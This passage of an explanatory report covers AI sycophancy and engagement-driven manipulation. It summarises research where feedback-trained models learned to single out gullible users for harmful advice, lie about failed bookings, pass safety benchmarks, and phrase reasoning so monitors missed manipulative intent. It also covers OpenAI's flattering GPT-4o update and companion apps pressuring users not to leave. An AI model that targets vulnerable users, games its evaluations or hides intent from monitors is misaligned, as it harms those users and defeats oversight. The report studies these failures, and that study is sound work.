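The ratings in the table are enough for a rough calculation of expected reward. Suppose the model can either be careful, replying as it did before training, or validate whatever the user wants to do, replying like the model trained only on gameable users. Validating gains 8.61 − 4.30 = 4.31 points with a gameable user and loses 6.79 − 1.42 = 5.37 points with anyone else. If q is the probability that a particular user is gameable, given everything the model can see, validating earns the higher expected rating when

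4.31q > 5.37(1 − q), which means q > 0.55.

If a model cannot tell users apart, q is the share of gameable users in the population, so the model should be careful with everyone unless more than 55 per cent are gameable. A model that can tell them apart does best by validating only the gameable users, however few they are.

| Strategy | Average rating if 2% are gameable | Average rating if 60% are gameable |
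| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful with everyone | 6.74 | 5.30 |
| Validates everyone | 1.56 | 5.73 |
| Validates only gameable users | 6.83 | 7.88 |

When 2 per cent of users are gameable, targeting them raises the overall average by only 0.09 points. But it adds 4.31 points in each conversation with a gameable user and doesn't lower the score in the others, so nothing in the objective counteracts it.

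The calculation also shows that a cue must be more distinctive when fewer users are gameable. With 2 per cent of users gameable, a cue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to push q above 0.55, whereas with half the users gameable, a cue 1.25 times as common is enough. The 2 per cent result comes from profiles with clear cues. When Williams and colleagues tested subtler ones, half the users were gameable.

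In the hardest of those tests, conversations with both groups opened identically and no profiles were given, so the model could distinguish users only by how they answered its first reply. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. If those rates held in a population with 2 per cent gameable users, about 93 per cent of the harmful conversations would be with people who rate such replies badly, so training would tend to suppress the behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a model can target a very small group that is easy to recognise, but not that it can target one that is hard to recognise.

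Another test used a cue unrelated to gullibility. Gameable users' profiles mentioned red objects, such as a lucky armband, and other users' profiles mentioned blue ones. The model learned to target the users with red objects faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may at first make the model more careful with them.

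### Why tests can look clean

The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users had an average rating of about 7.1, weighted by the size of each group, compared with 6.7 before training. A company that chose between the two versions by average rating would release the trained one, which targets gameable users.

Standard safety tests would not have stopped it either. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, all scored so that lower is better. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether its feedback on a piece of work changes when users say they like the work or wrote it.

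| Therapy model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored slightly better than the original, because the test prompts contained no sign that the user was gameable. Inspecting real conversations is more promising, but the sample has to be large. Even if every gameable user received a harmful reply, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of those users.

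Testers can also add the cue themselves. A model trained with 10 per cent gameable users advised against methamphetamine when asked about it directly, but recommended it when the prompt included two lines about the user's dependence on the chatbot. Testers might well think of trying dependence as a cue, but they would be unlikely to think of red armbands.

The researchers also had this model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and only occasionally mentioned exploiting the user's dependence. A monitor that searched for stated intentions to manipulate would have missed most cases. This evidence comes from reading examples, and the researchers used an extreme prompt in which they repeatedly pressed the model for its motives.

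### Attempts to prevent it

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harm fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The model's test scores improved much more, to 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity. The model was still harmful, but these scores made it look safer than the original model, which had never had the harmful training.

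The second method was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. The researchers tried a simple yes-or-no judgement, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version eliminated it, and none was clearly the best.

The filter caught most of the openly harmful replies in therapy and political conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. The team's explanation is that, among the replies that passed, the slightly more harmful ones consistently got higher ratings, and the model extrapolated from that pattern. If so, removing every clearly harmful example from a dataset would not be enough to make it safe.

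The filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of making them, a subtler manipulation that the filter missed. When the ticket system failed for someone who wanted to attend a film festival, the model remarked that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Users eventually discover a false booking, but someone who has lost interest in the festival may never learn that the ticket system failed. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each form of manipulation is removed.

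An audience member at the talk asked about identifying gameable users and excluding them from training. By the calculation above, this would remove the reward for targeting them, but Carroll had not tried it. Using paid raters would also help, since a model normally has no information about the individual rater and so cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. The model could still learn tricks that work on everyone, such as lying about an error that raters cannot see.

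### How far the result carries

Because the researchers told the simulated users what to like, the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward harmful replies, or whether a model could identify those people from their messages. Williams and colleagues answer that the result matters as long as a small minority behaves this way. Such a minority seems plausible, given that people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies more highly. But enjoying support in a quarrel is quite different from rewarding encouragement to relapse into addiction.

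Better user simulators would only partly settle this question. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that training a simulator to match the content of real users' messages does not necessarily make it harder to tell from a real person. It is also unclear whether such simulators reason like people.

Real users also give much less feedback than the simulator, which rated every reply. Meta's users hearted about one reply in a thousand. At that rate, a million replies would bring only about 20 hearts from a group making up 2 per cent of users, if they react as often as everyone else. The team argues that the number of examples matters more than their share. If so, a large platform could still collect enough over time. Companies also usually combine approval with other rewards, as Meta did, which could weaken the effect.

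The models were small by current standards. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test anything larger. A more capable model might recognise susceptible users more easily, or its safety training might hold up better. The conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the model. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not noticeably increase harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about attachment or delusions that develop over weeks.

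Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take dangerous actions occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. A news report about a man who died by suicide after talking with a Chai chatbot included screenshots of chatbot replies, which the researchers found consistent with their own model's behaviour. The resemblance doesn't establish the cause, since a chatbot fine-tuned on novels might write similar replies without any reward model.

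Later research has extended parts of the experiment. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences, which suggests that the problem extends beyond therapy-like conversations. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues more broadly that a model can become misaligned through repeated training on benign material. It includes a test with much gentler simulated users, who praise clear explanations and accept refusals without complaint. If the argument holds for ordinary praise, harm does not require gameable users.

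*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses people in the United States, Britain and India instead of simulated users, and measures changes in their beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether they work. It does not test whether training a model on users' approval would teach it to target some of them. Repeating the original experiment on real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. A company that already trains on user feedback could instead search its records for similar messages from users with different profiles and compare the replies.

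## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people too much. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened. OpenAI had trained the model on the approval of real users, whereas Williams and colleagues had used simulated ones.

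### How a useful signal tipped the balance

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

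In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can reply candidly or with flattery. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal scores the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. A third signal, for up-to-date information, gives both 0.6. The total reward is the weighted average of the three.

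| Weights (main / thumbs / up-to-date) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| 0.70 / 0 / 0.30 | 0.670 | 0.530 |
| 0.45 / 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.595 | 0.605 |

The candid reply still scores higher if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering reply scores higher if both are added. The up-to-date signal scores both replies equally, but it contributes to this reversal by reducing the weight on the main signal. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. The final difference in reward is tiny, but over many rounds of training it can lead to a large difference in behaviour.

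The real interaction between the changes may have been more complicated. Changes to memory and data can affect a model without working through the reward, and OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but later blamed the combination of changes, which it described as an early assessment. If the combination was to blame, reducing the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would not be enough, and OpenAI would also need to test each finished update for sycophancy, which it was not yet doing.

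### Why the update passed its tests

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models' mirroring of their users, but had not made this research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users rather than people with ordinary requests, such as for an opinion on a business plan.

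The A/B test also looked good, since the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies more highly.

The only warning came from staff who tried the model by hand, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over their impressions and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

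*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred replies from a version known internally as HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user.

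The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy.

### Withdrawal, and the version that replaced it

OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update, HH, on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of unearned praise. When one asked, mockingly, about opening a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

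The complaints came from vocal users, and OpenAI's accounts don't include figures showing whether average ratings fell. Most people may have liked HH as much as the test group did. Compliments may also be pleasant at first but become irritating with repetition, which a thumbs-up on a single reply would not capture.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a March version called GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering.

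HH, the April update, was the default for only a few days, but the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describes people using it for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer. Altman had begun receiving strange emails in March from people who believed the chatbot was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The update cannot account for harm in conversations before its release, or in most of those that took place months later.

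### Was ChatGPT optimised for engagement?

Critics who say that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT for engagement may mean that the company trained the model to increase engagement, chose which version to release based on engagement, or treated engagement as a business goal. It could have done any one of these without the others.

OpenAI trained the model on one form of engagement, thumbs-up reactions, but neither its own accounts nor the Times investigation reports that it rewarded the model for longer conversations or return visits. In this respect the update was closer to Meta's training on hearts than to Chai's continuation label. The tone team's complaint that HH prolonged conversations is therefore slightly puzzling, because training on hearts had made Meta's model ask fewer follow-up questions. Other parts of the update may have lengthened conversations, or OpenAI may have picked a version that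 happened to do so.

There is better evidence that OpenAI used return visits to help choose between versions. OpenAI says that its A/B tests compare usage patterns as well as ratings, and according to the employees, HH did better on both. Because both measures favoured HH, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have released it on return visits alone. Choosing once among a handful of finished models also optimises for a signal much less strongly than training on it millions of times.

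Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues had questioned why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The memo shows that growth in daily use remained a goal after the company had seen the risks, but it came six months after HH and so is not evidence of why OpenAI released that version.

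In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

OpenAI's statement and the investigation are largely compatible, because a company can be indifferent to how long a session lasts and still want people to come back every day. The disagreement is over what a return visit means, since both people who find ChatGPT useful for work and people who can no longer get through an evening without it will come back. OpenAI partly concedes this in its statement, promising to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer at the time.

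Hill and Valentino-DeVries's evidence supports the criticism that OpenAI had a warning about the model's behaviour and gave more weight to metrics that flattery could improve. They describe the harm as inadvertent, and none of this shows that OpenAI set out to flatter people or make them dependent.

### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model was less validating, and many users found it cold. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

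*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed a relationship with the model, for example as a friend or a source of comfort, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. About 6 per cent did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories, so these figures are not a breakdown of the protesters.

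Some posts described the model as irreplaceable. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Others wrote about grief and not getting to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost "friend of my heart".

Users still had ChatGPT, with the same name and much the same interface, so these reactions were to the loss of one model's way of talking. Some users experienced this as losing a particular individual. Their posts describe seeking comfort from the model when distressed and suffering when it was gone, both of which psychologists look for as signs of attachment.

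The posts don't show how common such bonds were, since they came from only 381 accounts and people may exaggerate in public. They also don't show that flattery created the bonds. Users also praised GPT-4o's creativity, and they weren't asking for the return of HH, which had been gone for more than three months.

Resentment at losing a choice was a separate part of the protest. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief or betrayal were no more common in those 31 posts. Lai treats this as only suggestive because the group is so small, but it is a reason not to assume that every protester was emotionally attached.

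*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) leans the other way, saying that research on companion apps supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. But people also campaign to keep products that serve them well, so a protest alone does not show whether the attachment is harmful.

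The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September, OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had selected. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that Turley confirmed the switch could happen mid-chat. People who had fought to get GPT-4o back could lose it in the emotional conversations for which some valued it most. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they covered access to the model, changes in its behaviour, and OpenAI's handling of those changes. Wu used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to code the posts.

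OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Business and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably counts users on free accounts, who could not choose the model, and if so it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could. The company also acknowledged that some users had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", and said that this preference had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This answers the complaint about choice, but it also lets people prone to dependence choose the style most likely to encourage it.

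### Testing for emotional reliance

In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In October it made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With advice from clinicians, it wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. It then trained the model to follow the guide. If a user says they prefer talking to AI over people, the model should respond kindly but encourage human contact.

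Using this guide, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The company warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change considerably.

On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of GPT-5's replies that followed the guide rose from 51 per cent in August to 98 per cent in October, according to OpenAI. The scoring was automated, and OpenAI had used the same guide in training. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers, though the two comparisons were different. Across the mental health topics they reviewed, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

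Progress since then has been uneven. On a similar test, OpenAI reported a score of 0.785 out of 1 for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and 0.955 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The faster Instant versions scored 0.945 and 0.938 respectively.

For newer models, OpenAI has made the tests more like real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and checked the results automatically. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that the share of replies breaking OpenAI's mental health rules would fall from about 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. In another test, simulated users hold long conversations designed to draw out bad replies, and graders check every message from the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance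 in this test. OpenAI's rules now say the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. They also bar romantic role-play with users believed to be under 18.

A model can pass these tests and still be sycophantic, since it can praise a bad business plan without encouraging users to depend on the model. GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any model OpenAI had made when the company retired it, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

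### An independent comparison

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface that ordinary users see. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns. They graded each reply for four undesirable behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four desirable ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help.

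GPT-4o showed about three times as much undesirable behaviour as GPT-5, measured by both how often it occurred and how strong it was. GPT-5 was only slightly better on the desirable behaviours, and it remained sycophantic and rarely disagreed with the user. Each model had only 14 conversations in each setting, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held with either grader's scores.

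The team also ran the same scenarios through the API, the connection that software developers use and most researchers rely on for testing. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. The researchers had assumed that the underlying models were the same, because OpenAI states in its documentation that the API versions exist for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour. When they retested one API version two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A sycophancy score for a named model may therefore not describe what its users encounter, or may soon stop doing so.

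## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

A company can make a chatbot prolong conversations through instructions in the system prompt, without using a reward model. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes the prompt for a conspiracy theorist character in Grok, xAI's chatbot, which includes the instruction to "keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate". A character's personality can have the same effect even if the prompt doesn't mention engagement. For example, a model told to play a jealous girlfriend will probably object when the user tries to leave.

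De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, counted how often companion apps respond to a goodbye with a message discouraging the user from leaving, and tested how such messages affect people.

### How the apps respond to a goodbye

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and found a farewell in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and about 12 per cent of those with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, with rates above 50 per cent among some of the longest. A goodbye therefore gives an app a clear sign that someone is about to leave, and it comes disproportionately from the most engaged users.

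The researchers then tested six popular apps. To collect enough farewells, they had GPT-4o pose as the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and say goodbye. They gathered 200 replies from each app, and two researchers sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds.

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
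| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer or explanation | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts out physically stopping the user, or forbids leaving | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies were of more than one kind.

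PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies, at 59 and 57 per cent, followed by Replika at 31, Character.ai at 26.5 and Chai at 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The study's headline average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; with it, the average would be 31 per cent.

These rates partly reflect which characters the researchers talked to. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they picked popular characters at random. Character.ai's users write their own characters, so some manipulative replies may come from one that a user wrote to be possessive. The categories are also broad enough to include remarks like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well make without being manipulative.

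Chai's low rate is surprising, because the company has used a reward model to choose replies that keep people talking. The rate may be low because the researchers reached Chai through its API, which might not choose replies the way the app does. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the manipulative replies came from training, developers' prompts or neither, or whether the apps' designers knew about them.

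### How much longer people stayed, and why

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 participants chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, then send one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

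| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit the app (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
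| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The researchers report up to 14 times as many messages, but that figure is so large because people who received a neutral farewell hardly wrote anything more. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer. Participants had also said goodbye because the software told them to, so they may have been easier to keep than people who had their own reason to leave.

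After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious or guilty the reply had made them feel, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer. This fits with people sending short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

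This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of times because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which participants rated only after deciding whether to stay. Politeness, which the questionnaire did not ask about, may also have mattered more than anger. When the researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, they found polite responses in 43 per cent and negative ones in 15 per cent. In three-quarters of these conversations, people said again that they wanted to leave.

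Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral farewell after five or fifteen minutes of chat. The reply raised curiosity from about 50 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it apparently doesn't depend on an existing bond. The researchers did not ask whether people found the extra conversation worthwhile or felt more attached to Jessie afterwards.

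### The cost to the company

Replies that sounded needy or controlling made participants much more inclined to quit the imaginary app and warn others about it. Participants also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit, with average ratings of 37 for restraint and 31 for emotional neglect, compared with 17 for the neutral farewell.

The "one more thing" reply did not measurably worsen answers to any of these questions, although participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. If this holds for real products, customer displeasure will deter companies from the cruder tactics but not from the most effective one. However, the comparison may understate how much that tactic puts people off, because the neutral farewell in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", whereas Jessie's had wished people a calm and peaceful day. The answers are also stated intentions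 about an app that nobody had used.

Character.ai, a companion business, faced legal trouble despite having many users. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after several families had sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would keep the service running while it looked for a buyer, and would close it if it received no suitable bid.

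It chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, on 2 December. The deal covers the app, the models and 21 million user accounts for $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is little more than a dollar an account, even if the technology is counted as worth nothing. The company puts the bid at over $32 million, but its figure includes non-cash payment.

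The sale is not yet final. State regulators are objecting, and the bankruptcy court has a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it expects to complete the sale around 31 December, that the buyer will keep the service running, and that under-18s' accounts will not transfer. The families' claims concern much more serious harms than manipulative farewells, and the company also cited operational problems, so the bankruptcy is not evidence that such farewells fail commercially.

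### Ani's affection score

In 2025, xAI added animated companions to Grok. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious, anime-style young woman. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* describes a moving avatar and a voice that displays emotion. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* calls Ani possessive and reports that the characters change as subscribers build a "relationship" with them.

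Ani also has a visible affection score, so users can watch that relationship progress. According to the software company CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, the score runs from −10 to +15 and has five levels, with exclusive responses and animations unlocked at the highest. Users, however, describe −10 to +15 as the range of points for each message, which raise or lower a running total.

Suppose a level takes 30 points (an invented figure). A user whose messages earn 6 points each would reach it after five messages, and if one insult lost them 10 points, they would need two more messages to make up for it. The user learns which messages earn points and has a reason to keep going until the next level. Chai used its users' behaviour to score the chatbot's replies. Ani's software scores the user instead, so it can shape what people do without any change to the model.

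Grok's website exposed the prompts for its characters, including some of Ani's instructions, 404 Media reported. An unofficial copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, gives Ani a small-town childhood, a dog called Dominus, and a list of likes and dislikes. Ani likes "genuine, easy-going flirting" and people with nerdy passions, and dislikes small talk that goes nowhere. If the score follows these preferences, users score higher when their conversation matches them.

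The scoring was still part of the product in January 2026, when Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, published *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). It had tested Grok for over two months with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. It found that users could raise a companion's relationship level by spending time talking to it and doing things it "likes". They could also unlock clothes for the companion by maintaining a "streak", an unbroken run of use. People lose a streak if they stay away, so they have a reason to return even when they have nothing to say.

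The companions also sent push notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual scenarios. Unlike replies to a goodbye, these notifications reach users who have already left. Common Sense Media did not report how often they arrived or how many people they brought back. It describes the companions as designed to create dependency, but its testers examined the product's features and did not measure dependence in users. Its review also does not separate the effect of the score from that of the voice or the animated body.

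### Deceptive patterns built on relationships

"Deceptive patterns", or "dark patterns", are interface designs that manipulate people into giving up money, time or data, such as a countdown timer that hurries a purchase. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to chatbots. Their definition covers designs that exploit the impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves.

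Researchers have identified seven patterns of chatbot behaviour: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, asking them for care, validating them excessively, and making them doubt their own judgement. The examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.ai characters.

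Companion apps can make money this way by arguing with users. Some users said their companion accused them of not really loving it. Such an accusation makes users want to repair the relationship. One user explained that arguing quickly used up the free message limit, after which they had to pay.

Other examples involve more immediate danger. When a user worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew, a romantic companion chatbot replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. A Character.ai character suggested that a user who disliked their psychiatric medication hide the pills and pretend to have taken them.

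The paper gives no rates, so it cannot show how common these patterns are. Some of its examples also fit the definition poorly. In one, Claude thanked "my human romantic partner" in the acknowledgements of an essay, which led the user to begin a romantic relationship with it. This may have been the model's mistake, and it is hard to see how it benefited the product. Hiniker and colleagues accept that training could produce harmful patterns that nobody intended, but "deceptive" then describes the effect rather than the motive.

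They propose five remedies for discussion:

- Companies should design for attachment only when it serves a specific goal of the user's, as rapport might in therapy.
- Chatbots should routinely steer people back towards relationships with other people.
- Companies should never optimise for engagement or attachment metrics.
- Developers should regularly test chatbots against benchmarks based on research into manipulative and insecure relationships.
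- A team of chatbots could serve each user, which the paper calls a "hive mind", so that no single personality becomes the object of attachment.

A ban on optimising for engagement would cover Chai's reward model and probably Ani's streaks, but not a clingy character that a user wrote for fun. Benchmarks could detect clinginess whatever its origin. The hive mind, a team of chatbots, is the most speculative proposal. Interviewees disliked it when an upgrade changed their companion's personality, much as many ChatGPT users disliked losing GPT-4o. Hiniker and colleagues expect a team of chatbots to limit attachment without causing that distress, but they have not tested this.

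### Companions as chosen entertainment

The main objection to calling these designs deceptive is that adults choose and enjoy them. Someone who opens an app to talk to a possessive goth girlfriend should expect her to be possessive. The reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm is recognisably role-play, and "one more thing" works much like a television cliffhanger. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite earlier research in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness.

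There is demand for such characters. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reported that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, some from people who wanted fewer restrictions. A rule that made every companion mild and quick to say goodbye would make the product worse for these customers.

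But people can choose a character without wanting everything it does. One woman told Hiniker and colleagues that her companion often said things like "Don't abandon me" in the middle of cheerful conversations. She disliked this, but felt bad pressing the button for a different reply because it seemed like ignoring what the companion had said. Her continued use would look like enjoyment in the company's figures. Replika's manipulative replies, which made up 31 per cent of its responses to goodbyes, are also harder to defend as role-play because the app presents itself as a caring companion rather than a cast of fictional characters.

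The defence also depends on users being adults. Common Sense Media found that teenagers could reach Grok's adult companions by giving a false age. Even Good Rudi, the red panda that Grok offers to under-18s, began answering in the adult companions' voices and producing sexual content during long conversations.

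## Voice systems that read a user's mood and laugh

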